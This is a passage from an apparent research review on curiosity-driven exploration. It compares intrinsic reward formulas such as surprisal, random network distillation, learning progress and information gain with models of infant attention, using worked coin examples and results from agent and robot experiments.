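We should first ask whether an agent's surroundings recur and whether the agent can remember them. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on reward alone, with no bonus for exploring. In one task, three slot machines kept the same odds for a block of rounds and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the play of an agent that knows the odds, the agents scored 0.70 when blocks lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.51 for ten rounds, 0.33 for three and 0.04 for one. When the agents could use only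 the last 32 tokens of their history, they scored −0.05 even in the long blocks.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs both recurrence and memory. Part of this result is inevitable because they infer exploration mainly from reward. If the odds change after every round, no strategy can beat chance, so a score near zero doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring. They also found that agents still explored the slot machines when training counted only the current round's reward. An agent in a recurring environment can therefore explore without having worked out that the information will be useful later.

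It also matters whether the agent chooses what comes next. Dubey and Griffiths' agent has no control over which items come up. But someone playing slot machines chooses which machine to play next, so having played one often doesn't mean they will need it again. In that case, Dubey and Griffiths argue, uncertain options should be the most attractive, other things being equal.

A similar check applies to noise, because a learner that keeps returning to a noisy source may be slowly learning something it expects to use. In the simplified example, a stimulus with s = 20 stays more attractive than an equally noisy new one for 378 encounters. The noisy-TV problem arises only when the agent stays even though nothing is left to learn.

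Whether the new or the familiar is worth attending to also depends on what the information is for. Suppose someone will leave their usual café only after reading two good reviews of a rival. One good review changes nothing by itself, but once they have read it, a second could make them switch. They may then do better to read more about that rival than about a café they know nothing about. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, analyse how to choose the best of several alternatives with a limited budget for measuring them. If many of the alternatives are identical, spreading the budget evenly is often worse than leaving a few unmeasured and concentrating on the others. This favours partly known options even if need never changes. However, the result depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity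 in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout and another almost never does.

A preference for the familiar can also have causes unrelated to future use. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people usually explored the option they knew less about, but chose the better-known one when their overall uncertainty was highest. The researchers attribute this to limits on memory and processing. *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* suggests that gaps in knowledge are another cause. After trying to recall the names of faces they had studied, adults preferred to look up those names over new ones, most strongly when they were moderately confident of their answers. Trying to recall a name doesn't make the person more likely to reappear, although participants may have taken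 the question as a sign that they would be asked it again.

### Fitting need after the fact

A researcher can explain almost any preference after seeing it if the need term is flexible. The simplified example adds 1 to every count. If the learner adds 0.1 instead, the first encounter raises need elevenfold, and even the clear stimulus has a familiarity phase, which lasts until the seventeenth encounter. If it adds 10, the noisy stimulus no longer has a familiarity phase. In Karni and colleagues' full model, a researcher can adjust α, λ, the number of features and the strength of the learner's prior beliefs. The *eLife* assessment of *A stimulus-computable rational model of habituation in infants and adults* warns about less specified models that can fit any pattern after the fact, and a need term chosen to match the looking times would have the same fault.

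Dubey and Griffiths avoided this by setting the chance of each question themselves and telling participants the rule before they chose. With infants, an experimenter could make some toys return throughout a session and others appear only once, then predict which toys the infants will watch once they have learned both kinds equally well. For an artificial agent, the evaluator can count how often files, pages or tasks recur in its environment and fix the estimate of need before looking at the agent's choices.

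## Working out what each training objective rewards

An evaluator can find out what would be worth learning in an agent's environment by counting what recurs there, but whether the agent tries to learn it depends on what its training rewarded. Curiosity rewards are formulas, so the evaluator can calculate the reward each one gives in a particular situation before running the agent.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, begin with the reward that designers would use if they could. Let L_μ(θ) be the model's average error on a fixed exam μ, a set of situations that the designers want it to predict well. An action that changes the model from θ to θ′ earns

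r = L_μ(θ) − L_μ(θ′).

The agent can't raise this reward by moving somewhere easy to predict, because it is tested on the same situations wherever it goes. But running the test after every step is too slow, and in an unfamiliar environment nobody knows which situations to include. Practical curiosity rewards use substitutes that are faster to compute, but each sometimes rewards the wrong behavior.

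Four simple sources bring out the differences. Each shows heads or tails whenever the agent looks.

- The two-headed coin always lands heads, and the learner knows this.
- The stuck coin always lands the same way. The learner doesn't know which way, and gives each side a 50% chance.
- The fair coin lands either way at random, and the learner knows the odds.
- The cipher follows a fixed rule that is too hard for the learner, which keeps giving each side a 50% chance.

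*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists causes of prediction error that fit these cases. The learner errs on the stuck coin because it has too little data, on the fair coin because the source is random, and on the cipher because its model is too limited. The paper also lists a fourth cause, which is training that fails to find the best model available. From outside, the resulting error looks the same as the error on the cipher.

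### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is surprisal itself, r = −log₂ p(x). *Driven by Compression Progress* dates Jürgen Schmidhuber's first reward for prediction error to 1990, and he published the idea in 1991. The surprisal reward is always zero on the two-headed coin. On the stuck coin it is 1 bit for the first toss and zero afterwards. On the fair coin and the cipher it is 1 bit per toss forever.

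This is the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues point out that a coin flip can cause it as well as a screen of static. An agent that keeps watching a fair coin is maximising its reward correctly. Its designers wrongly assumed that a large prediction error now means a large improvement later. According to Kim and colleagues, that holds only if the model can learn the source and improves steadily as it learns.

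Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to keep the error and remove the noise. They imagine an agent watching leaves in a breeze, whose exact positions it will never predict. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module trains one network to compare two successive observations and infer which action the agent took between them. The features φ that this network learns need to record only what helps it identify the action. A second network predicts the features of the next observation, and its error is the reward:

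r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(next) − φ(next)‖²,

where η sets the scale. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so the features should leave them out. They should also leave out a fair coin that someone else tosses. But if the agent tosses the coin, a change from heads to tails is evidence that it did so, and the features have a reason to record the result. The error then never falls to zero. Elmoznino and colleagues note that methods of this type remain sensitive to noise that the agent's own actions produce. The training also gives the features little reason to record a car driven by someone else, which Pathak and colleagues did want them to include because it can affect the agent.

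### Novelty

A novelty reward depends on how familiar an observation is, whether or not the agent predicted it. The simplest version is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, including the current one. Counting works badly with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly, so Burda and colleagues use Random Network Distillation (RND). A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The reward is the predictor's error:

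r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but f̂ reproduces them more accurately for images that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying share of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the share rose.

RND at first rewards the agent for all four sources, even the two-headed coin, because f̂ may not have been trained on a picture even if the agent could predict what it would show. After the agent has seen both faces many times, the reward for all four sources is close to zero. The fair coin doesn't hold the agent's attention, because f gives the same face the same numbers every time.

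A source with more possible pictures may keep producing reward. Twenty fair coins have 1,048,576 possible arrangements, so after 100 throws of the whole set, the next arrangement will almost certainly be new and the count-based reward will still be at its maximum of 1. For a single coin thrown 100 times, it has fallen to about 0.14. This is why Kim and colleagues expect novelty rewards to favour noisy data, whereas Burda and colleagues present RND as a way around noise. RND removes the randomness from what f̂ has to predict, but it can't stop a noisy source from supplying new images. Whether a screen of static keeps producing reward depends on how well f̂ generalises from one image of static to the next.

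If f̂ generalises too well, the reward disappears everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks; the other is the need to initialise the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

### Learning progress

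A learning-progress reward pays for improvement. Measured in bits, the improvement on the event just seen is

r = log₂ p_new(x) − log₂ p_old(x).

Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this type in 1991. *Driven by Compression Progress* applies it to the agent's whole history, so the reward is the number of bits the improved model saves in storing everything the agent has seen. The stuck coin yields 1 bit of reward once, when the learner's probability for the side that came up rises from 50% to 100%. The other three sources yield no reward because the learner's forecasts for them never change.

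Neural networks learn in small steps, so the change after one observation is often too small to measure reliably. The robot that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner described in 2007 compared average errors over a longer period. As Desvaux and colleagues explain, the system gradually divides the robot's experience into regions and tracks the prediction error in each. If ē is the average error in a region, the reward is roughly

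r = ē(earlier) − ē(recently).

Because progress is measured separately in each region, the robot can't earn a reward by turning from a fluttering leaf to a blank wall. The robot favours regions with high progress but sometimes chooses others, since it can't detect progress in a region it never visits.

Kim and colleagues compare the current model with a slowly updated copy of itself. After each update, the copy moves a little towards the current model:

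θ_copy ← γ · θ_copy + (1 − γ) · θ_new.

The reward is the prediction error of a lagging copy of the model minus the current model's error. The parameter γ controls the lag, which is about 2,000 updates at the published setting of 0.9995. If the lag is too short, the agent may give up on things that are slow to learn. If it is too long, the agent overestimates how much it can still improve. Earlier versions stored a separate old model for each step of lag, which made lags of more than about three steps impractical for large networks.

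Because of the lag, the reward also continues after the learning has finished. Suppose the model learns the stuck coin at once and the copy's forecast moves in step with the copy's weights. The reward is 1 bit at first, is still about 0.4 bits after 1,400 updates, and falls below 0.01 bits only after about 8,600. An agent that stays with something it has already learned may therefore be receiving a delayed reward for progress, without being attracted to noise.

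Prediction error remains in use. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, reward simulated robots for it, and also propose a version that compares each error e with a slowly updated estimate b of the error to expect in that situation:

r = max(0, log e − log b).

This removes the reward for a fair coin if e is the squared error. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, a forecast of 0.5 always misses by the same amount, so e equals b. Some noise can still produce reward, because the formula counts errors above b and ignores errors below it. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best forecast is 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 for heads and 0.81 for tails, or 0.09 on average. If b settles at that average, heads give no reward and tails give about 2.2. The agent then receives an average of about 0.22 per toss indefinitely, although it has nothing left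 to learn.

### Disagreement and information gain

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models on different random samples of the agent's experience and reward the variance of their predictions:

r = average over i of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖².

Here fᵢ is model i's prediction of what will follow action a, and f̄ is the average prediction. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, all five models predict about 0.5. The variance is then only about 0.002, although each model still has a squared error of about 0.25 on every toss. If three models predict heads for the stuck coin and two predict tails, the variance is 0.24, and it falls to zero once all five have learned which side it shows. The reward requires the models to start with different predictions. If all five started at 0.5, the variance, and therefore the reward, would be zero before they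 had seen a single toss.

The result for the cipher is disputed. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict, though not random. They expect the models to settle on the same average guess, which would free the robot to try other things. Kim and colleagues object that models of a complicated source may never settle on the same guess, in which case the reward would persist.

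Disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it for every available action before taking any of them, as it could with expected information gain.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward information gain more directly. Their model keeps a probability distribution over its own weights θ, and the reward is

r = D(beliefs about θ after ‖ beliefs about θ before).

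The first toss of the stuck coin gives a reward of 1 bit because it eliminates one of two equally likely theories. Tossing the two-headed coin or the fair coin gives no reward. Exact beliefs about the weights of a neural network are too hard to calculate, so Houthooft and colleagues give each weight its own bell curve. After seeing the outcome of each action, they score the action by how far the curves moved.

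For the cipher, information gain depends on which rules the learner can consider. Suppose a secret key of 128 binary digits determines the output. An ideal learner that could test every key would gain about 1 bit from each of the first 128 or so outputs and nothing after that, while a learner that can't consider cipher rules would gain nothing from any output.

Designers often rescale these rewards. Houthooft and colleagues divide each information gain by a median of recent ones, and Burda and colleagues divide the RND reward by a running measure of how much the agent's returns vary. Rescaling makes training easier, but it can enlarge a reward that should have faded. For example, a learner might start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After 100 evenly split tosses, it gains only about 0.007 bits from the next one. If nothing else has given it larger gains recently,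 dividing by a typical recent gain turns this into a reward of about 1. An evaluator therefore needs the formula as the designers implemented it, including any rescaling.

### Prediction without a curiosity reward

When a system's prediction loss doesn't select its actions and it has no curiosity reward, none of the four sources provides any reward, so any preference must come from some other signal.

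In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, Li (2026) builds an agent with this separation. One network learns to predict the next set of sensor readings, and a separate evaluator scores the agent's actions, favouring those after which prediction errors shrink and penalising those after which they persist or grow. When Li reversed the evaluator's sign, its top-ranked action never matched the original evaluator's. An observer could not have told from the predictor's loss alone which of these opposite preferences the agent had.

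A designer could also reward low error on whatever the agent is currently watching, with r = log₂ p(x). This reward is surprisal with the sign reversed, so its maximum is zero, which the agent gets from watching anything it can predict perfectly.

The table shows what each reward pays, in bits where the formula gives bits.

| Reward | Two-headed coin | Stuck coin | Fair coin | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
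| Surprisal | 0 | 1, then 0 | 1 forever | 1 forever |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0 | Positive, then 0 | Persists if the agent tosses it | Persists if the agent operates it |
| RND | Positive, then 0 | Positive, then 0 | Positive, then 0 | Positive, then 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress against a slow copy | 0 | 1, then a slow decline | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | Positive, then 0 | Fades to 0 | Disputed |
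| Information gain | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low current error | 0 | −1, then 0 | −1 forever | −1 forever |
| No curiosity reward | None | None | None | None |

Surprisal produces attachment to noise, and a reward for low current error produces a retreat to the known.

### How learning progress favours the moderately predictable

None of these formulas rewards moderate surprisal itself. The stuck coin and the fair coin are equally unpredictable on the first toss, but learning progress rewards only the stuck coin. A learner that needs time to master things can still develop a preference for moderately predictable ones.

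Suppose the error on each source starts at 1 bit and falls exponentially, as

E(t) = e^(−t/τ),

where t is the time spent on the source and a larger τ means slower learning. The rate of progress is then E(t)/τ. The table compares three learnable sources with a fair coin, after the learner has spent equal time on each.

| Source | Error after 10 minutes | Progress per minute after 10 minutes | Progress per minute after 100 minutes |
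|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = 1 minute) | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| Moderate (τ = 10 minutes) | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.000005 |
| Hard (τ = 100 minutes) | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

After equal time t on each source, the rate of progress on a source is E · ln(1/E) / t, where E is the remaining error in bits. Plotted against E, this rate is an inverted U that peaks at about 0.37 bits. After 10 minutes, an agent that follows progress prefers the moderate source, and after 100 minutes it prefers the hard one. An agent that follows surprisal prefers the fair coin at both times.

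Kim and colleagues illustrate the same idea with an infant on a playground bench, who tires of a motionless ball, a merry-go-round and rustling leaves, then settles on a parent playing peekaboo. The pattern appears only when the agent has a suitable range of sources. If the agent had only the moderate source, the hard source and the fair coin, an observer who tested it after 100 minutes might conclude that it liked difficult things.

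### Separating information from noise

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that expected surprisal equals expected information gain plus irreducible noise. This explains why surprisal and information gain agree about some coins and not others. The proof starts with an ideal learner, whose average surprisal equals the entropy of its forecast, H(x | history). If the learner also knew θ, the true workings of the source, its average surprisal would be H(x | history, θ), which is the irreducible noise. The difference between the two is how much the next observation is expected to reveal about θ, which is the expected information gain. The stuck coin's first toss has 1 bit of surprisal, all of it information gain. Each toss of the fair coin also has 1 bit, but all of it is noise.

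The cipher doesn't fit this identity because the learner is not ideal. Elmoznino and colleagues handle such cases by adding a term for how far the model's forecast is from the ideal one. Once an ideal learner would have identified the key, the output contains neither information nor noise, so this term accounts for the whole bit. An agent rewarded for surprisal can therefore keep seeking output that its own model predicts poorly, even where nothing is random.

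### Why an in-context learner's predictions are not enough

Designers usually calculate learning progress or information gain by repeatedly updating a model while the agent explores, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether a sequence model with frozen weights could provide the same reward. They consider every reward that uses finitely many of the model's predictions, including predictions made with some observations hidden. For each such reward, they prove that its expected value differs from the expected information gain in at least one environment. The result applies to environments with some randomness in which the current state affects the next one.

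Their proof can be pictured with a light that is either on or off. At each step it switches with a hidden probability θ, which is less than one half. The model has no output for θ. It gives only the probabilities of sequences, averaged over the possible values of θ. For a sequence with k switches in n steps, that probability is

½ · average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Multiplying this out leaves only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. If two environments share all of these averages, the model makes identical predictions in both for sequences of length n, and any reward based on those predictions has the same expected value. But information gain also depends on the average noise, which no finite set of these averages determines because the formula for noise contains logarithms of θ.

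For example, one environment might set θ to 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, and another might set it to 0.05, 0.2 or 0.35 with probabilities of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. The averages of θ, θ² and θ³ are the same in both, so any given sequence of four observations is equally likely in either environment. But the first step provides 0.047 bits of information about θ in the first environment and 0.050 in the second, so no reward calculated from those four observations can match both values.

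The difference in this example is only about 6%. The theorem rules out a reward that is exactly right in every environment, but not a useful approximation. A reward that used longer sequences could distinguish these two environments but would fail on some other pair.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that measures how much an observation x improves the model's predictions for the rest of the episode:

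r_sum = Σ [log₂ p(x′ | history with x) − log₂ p(x′ | history with x hidden)],

where the sum covers every later observation x′. In the example of the light, part of this reward has nothing to do with learning θ. Seeing that the light is on helps to predict whether it will be on at the next step, even for a model that knows θ exactly. In theory, designers could remove this part by leaving a long gap after x and then scoring a long run of later observations. The reward becomes exact only as both lengths grow without limit, and sequence models cope poorly with long gaps in what they have observed.

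The problem does not arise in Bayesian experimental design, the study of how to choose informative experiments, where each result depends on the chosen action and on θ but not on the current state. Coin tosses and separate laboratory tests of the same material are examples. Here, the information gain is always at least the expected value of r_sum and at most the expected learning progress.

For example, suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. The first toss provides 0.28 bits of information about the bias. The learning-progress reward for that toss is 0.42 bits, while r_sum averages 0.08 bits if one more toss follows, 0.22 if ten follow and 0.27 if a hundred follow. Learning progress also approaches the information gain as the tosses continue, but only because both fall towards zero.

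Designers can measure learning progress with a frozen model in this setting too. They add the result to its context, enter the same action again, and check the probability it now gives the same result. In simulations of this kind, Elmoznino and colleagues found that both rewards worked despite noise, whereas surprisal did worse than random choice. They had trained their sequence models on environments like those in the tests. They warn that large general-purpose models often predict very differently from an ideal learner, so the same calculation could be much less reliable with a commercial language model.

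### Matching infants and machines

Most of the infant experiments put one thing in front of the infant and recorded when the infant looked away, whereas most artificial agents choose where to go next. The decision to look away depends on the value of leaving, which in RANCH is a fixed amount that the infant could learn elsewhere. The curiosity formulas above don't include this value. To compare agents with infants, an evaluator could let the agent leave for a fixed reward of, say, 0.1 bits per step. An agent rewarded for surprisal would stay with the fair coin forever, while one rewarded for learning progress would leave at once.

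Kim and colleagues' agent is closer to an infant in this respect. It sits in the middle of a room, and at each step it can only turn left or right by one of four angles or keep its direction. But it still learns where to look from past rewards, and those rewards change as its predictor improves, so it may keep turning towards something that has recently stopped giving rewards.

Artificial agents may also plan for rewards much further ahead. Burda and colleagues let the expected curiosity reward carry over from one game to the next, so the risk of losing doesn't deter the agent from trying a difficult move that could open a new room. Such an agent may pass through a dull place to reach an interesting one, while the infant models in this comparison are mostly based on the value of the next look.

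| Infant account | Closest machine reward | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation followed by novelty preference | RND | RND pays for a new picture even if the agent knew exactly what it would show. |
| Hunter and Ames's switch from familiar to new | Learning progress | Progress favours the familiar picture only if learning starts slowly and then speeds up. |
| Goldilocks effect | Learning progress in a learner that needs time | A fair coin can stay close to the surprisal that infants prefer, but it offers no progress. |
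| Information gain received, as in the wandering-shape task | Bayesian information gain, scored after the outcome | The infant studies compare successive forecasts, while the machine reward compares beliefs about the model's weights. |
| Expected information gain, as in RANCH | Ensemble disagreement | RANCH includes a value for looking elsewhere. Disagreement does not, and it misses anything about which all the models share the same ignorance. |
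| Karni and colleagues' gain multiplied by need | Reduction in error on a fixed exam | The infant model estimates from past encounters what will return, while designers choose what goes on the exam. |

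## What happens when curious agents are run

A curiosity formula gives the reward for one look at one source. An agent's behavior over thousands of steps also depends on how fast it learns and what its surroundings offer. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner demonstrated this in 2007 with a robot dog that they rewarded for learning progress. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or swat. The robot started with easy activities and moved to harder ones as the easy ones stopped yielding progress. Nobody had programmed that order, but the researchers had supplied activities of graded difficulty through their choice of toys and of the robot's few movements.

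### Agents rewarded for prediction error

Prediction error is easier to compute at scale. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used it to train agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without rewarding them for their score or signalling the end of a game. The agents predicted features of the next screen, because raw pixels worked badly. With features learned by inferring the agent's own actions, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. With features from an untrained network, they did so in 70%. Another agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

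In Breakout, a player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and the agent's prediction errors grow. Losing restores the full wall, which is predictable because the agent has seen it many times. The agent therefore avoids losing, though an observer might think it wanted to survive or win. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players through a series of new challenges. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where seeking novelty doesn't raise the score or the agent explores poorly, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

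The same team then tested the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the farthest room never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Features learned by inferring the agent's actions could not reliably filter out this noise, because a change of channel is evidence of what the agent just did.

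*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests whether static keeps producing reward under RND, which RND's formula leaves open. Its grid has 900 cells. 450 are learnable because their picture is fixed, and the rest are noisy, each showing 200 random pixels that change on every visit. After 35,000 steps, a predictor trained on the experience of a randomly wandering agent had an average error of 2.35 on the learnable cells. The error was 2.22 when RND was computed from the agent's position, too close to random wandering to count as an improvement, and 6.84 when it was computed from the pixels. Guessing one half for every pixel, the best possible strategy on a noisy cell, gives 7.07. The pixel-based agent had therefore learned very little about the learnable cells, presumably because each burst of static looked new. Evaluators need to know a novelty reward's input as well as its formula.

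### Choosing what to watch and touch

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated room, 10 metres square, where it could move around and push up to two objects if they were within 2 metres. One network learned either to predict the effects of the agent's actions or to infer which action had caused a change. The agent favoured actions on which it expected that network to make large errors.

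The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view, then turned to the objects. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) reports the same sequence. Prediction error fell while the agent learned about its own motion and rose again when it began to play with the object, so anyone tracking only the error would have thought the agent was getting worse. The agent eventually interacted with the object about 60% of the time, while comparison agents almost never did.

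Haber and colleagues' agent had no protection against unlearnable problems, and it could create them without randomness. For example, if the agent pressed an object straight into the floor, the object stayed still no matter how hard the agent pushed. A network could never infer the force from the images, so the agent could keep earning reward for the action.

Kim and colleagues made an agent choose between watching learnable and unlearnable things. The agent stayed in one place and could see only one quarter of its room at a time, and each quarter had its own spheres. Some spheres stayed still, shuttled back and forth or moved at random. Others chased each other, visited a series of objects or played peekaboo, hiding when the agent stared and coming out when the agent looked away. In one case, a sphere moved at random and another copied it after a delay. The copier looks as erratic as the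 original, but an agent that remembers the original's path can predict the copier's path exactly.

The agent that followed learning progress concentrated on complex, learnable behaviour and built a better predictive model than agents rewarded using random network distillation (RND) or ensemble disagreement. The spheres had no faces or other markings, so any preference for the lifelike ones had to come from their motion. Infants also favour lifelike motion, but their preference for people could come partly from attention to faces, which this experiment deliberately excluded.

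In October 2026, Zarifis and colleagues asked whether curiosity about the effects of actions improves a simulated robot arm's vision. Their baseline robot sought images that its vision network reconstructed badly. They then also rewarded the robot for movements whose effects it failed to predict. The table shows each network's error on 3,000 unseen images after 10 million steps.

| What guided the robot | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Change from baseline |
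|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.08 | 25.9% worse |
| Poorly reconstructed images (baseline) | 3.24 | – |
| Prediction error alone | 3.12 | 3.7% better |
| Both rewards, raw prediction error | 3.02 | 6.8% better |
| Both rewards, error relative to its expected level | 2.77 | 14.5% better |

Three repetitions with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 1.8% for the baseline and 4.1% for the best method, so the 14.5% improvement is convincing, but the 3.7% improvement could be chance. With raw prediction error, the robot made large, jerky movements because a bigger movement changes the image more and produces a bigger error. Scoring each error against its expected level made the movements smoother.

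When the researchers added objects to the scene, the robot with the best method moved them up to 17.9 cm per rollout on average, compared with 12.2 cm for the baseline robot. Like Haber and colleagues' agent, it had learned about its own body before it encountered any objects. But Zarifis and colleagues imposed that order by starting with an empty scene, so only Haber and colleagues' experiment is evidence that curiosity can produce it.

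### An infant that chooses its next picture

Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, did without a separate reward. They simulated an infant with a small network that tries to reproduce drawings of invented animals, which vary in leg length, neck length, tail width and ear separation. If i is the true value of a feature and o is the network's version of it, the learning rule changes the connections in proportion to (i − o) · o · (1 − o). The curious network chose whichever remaining drawing had the largest

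score = |(i − o) · o · (1 − o)|.

The first factor is the error. The other two measure plasticity, or how readily the network can change its output. After eight drawings, the researchers tested how well the network had learned the category. A network that has learned what a typical animal looks like should make most of its errors on animals with extreme features. The table gives the median share of test error on those animals, where 0.5 would mean the network had formed no category.

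| How the order of drawings was chosen | Share of error on extreme animals |
|---|---|
| By the researchers, most varied | 0.99 |
| By the network, error × plasticity | 0.97 |
| By the network, least like the current drawing | 0.91 |
| At random | 0.83 |
| By the researchers, moderately varied | 0.79 |
| By the network, error alone | 0.77 |
| By the researchers, least varied | 0.76 |
| By the network, plasticity alone | 0.75 |

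Of the four rules the network could use to choose for itself, error multiplied by plasticity was the best. Choosing by error alone scored lower than a random order.

The evidence from infants covers only part of this table. Mather and Plunkett showed the drawings to 48 ten-month-olds in fixed orders. Infants who saw the most varied orders later looked longer at the extreme animals, while those who saw the least varied orders showed no preference. The network reproduced the advantage of varied orders, but it also formed a category after the least varied ones. The infants never chose their own order, so the network's choices are a prediction about infants. The network also saw each drawing only once, so it could not show a preference for returning to a familiar one.

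The curious network's orders ranked between 34th and 50th from the most varied out of 281 possible levels of average difference between successive drawings. That puts them in the top fifth, though Twomey and Westermann describe them as intermediate in complexity. In 18 of 24 runs, the network first chose the largest difference available, then the smallest, then a middling one. Averaging over the sequence would suggest a preference for moderate novelty that the network rarely showed in any single choice.

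The score itself follows an inverted U. For a feature whose true value is 1, it equals o(1 − o)², where o is the network's output. This is zero when the network is exactly right, peaks when o is one third, and returns to zero when the network is as wrong as it can be. The score falls for large errors because the units respond along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit whose output is near the wrong extreme hardly changes. The fall also depends on measuring error by its square. With cross-entropy, the measure used to train language models, the plasticity factor cancels at the output and the change grows with the error. The peak at moderate novelty therefore comes from this network's learning rule, and we can't expect it in every network that learns to predict.

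### An infant that kicks a mobile

When experimenters tie a mobile to one of a six-month-old's limbs, the infant soon moves that limb more than the others. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, using a network that controls four limbs through 600 muscle commands and predicts what the mobile will do. The model keeps a table of interest values for ten levels of activity in each limb. A surprising result sets the value for that level to 1, and a correctly predicted result lowers it by 0.1. Learning pushes the network towards the levels with the highest values while reducing its prediction errors.

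The researchers ran 20 simulated infants in each of two conditions and compared them with recordings of 20 and 18 real ones. In one condition, the mobile responded fully once the limb's activity passed a threshold. In the other, it responded in proportion to the activity.

| Finding in infants | Model |
|---|---|
| The connected limb moves more | Reproduced, but after more than a minute instead of within the first |
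| Infants move more than a control group whose mobile moves independently of them | Reproduced, but with a smaller gap, and reversed for the first two minutes in the threshold condition |
| The effect is clearer with a threshold than with a proportional response | Reproduced |
| Some infants move more for a moment after disconnection | Appears in the average for the proportional condition, but not clearly in individual runs |
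| Activity varies greatly between and within infants | Not reproduced |

The model could no longer identify the connected limb when the researchers removed either learning from prediction errors or the push towards interesting movements. It also needed a moderate amount of random variation in its movements, and failed with almost none or with three times the usual amount. These tests don't establish that infants need the same things, partly because Spisak and colleagues chose the learning rate that best matched the infant data.

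Simpler models also reproduce the main effect. Spisak and colleagues describe one by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues that repeats movements which produce an effect, without predicting anything. Another, by Kelso and Fuchs, treats the limb and mobile as coupled moving parts and uses no reward. A burst of movement after disconnection would support a model with prediction, but infants show it too inconsistently to settle the question.

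Extra movement is also a poor measure of interest, even within Spisak and colleagues' own model. In a run they show in detail, the connected limb moved the most, but interest in it was low at the levels where it mostly moved, because the model had learned to predict the result. Interest in the other three limbs stayed fairly high at every level, because their movements gave the model no reliable information about the mobile.

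The shift from familiar to new that Hunter and Ames described has a similar problem, because a model can produce it without calculating information gain or need. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes such a model, whose preference depends on how strongly its simulated excitatory and inhibitory neurons interact. Stronger interactions let it form working memories quickly, so it recognises known objects and goes on to explore new ones.

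### Which objective builds the best world model

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, November 2026) compared 24 objectives within one learning system. Nine were curiosity rewards based on prediction, including RND and learning progress. Four rewarded visits to rarely seen states. The other eleven rewarded competence, meaning that the agent's choices had distinguishable effects. Each agent explored without a task and trained a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The researchers then tested how well that model supported new tasks, immediately or after some practice.

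The curiosity family did best overall. Its top four methods averaged 83 on a scale from 0 (last place) to 100 (first place), against 65 for the methods based on rare states and 53 for those based on competence. This comparison favours families with more methods, because Keller and colleagues picked the best four of nine curiosity rewards but had to use all four of the rare-state methods. Pretraining with Proto-RL, a rare-state method, raised scores by an average of 25.8% of the fully trained score, more than any gain they quote for a curiosity method.

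The winner changed with the task:

- In 25 simulated movement tasks with body sensors, ensemble disagreement, Never Give Up and a new information-gain method called CIG came out near the top. Many methods matched agents trained on the task itself.
- Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, when agents had no practice with the game's rewards. The best method reached only 51% of the trained agent's score.
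- After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

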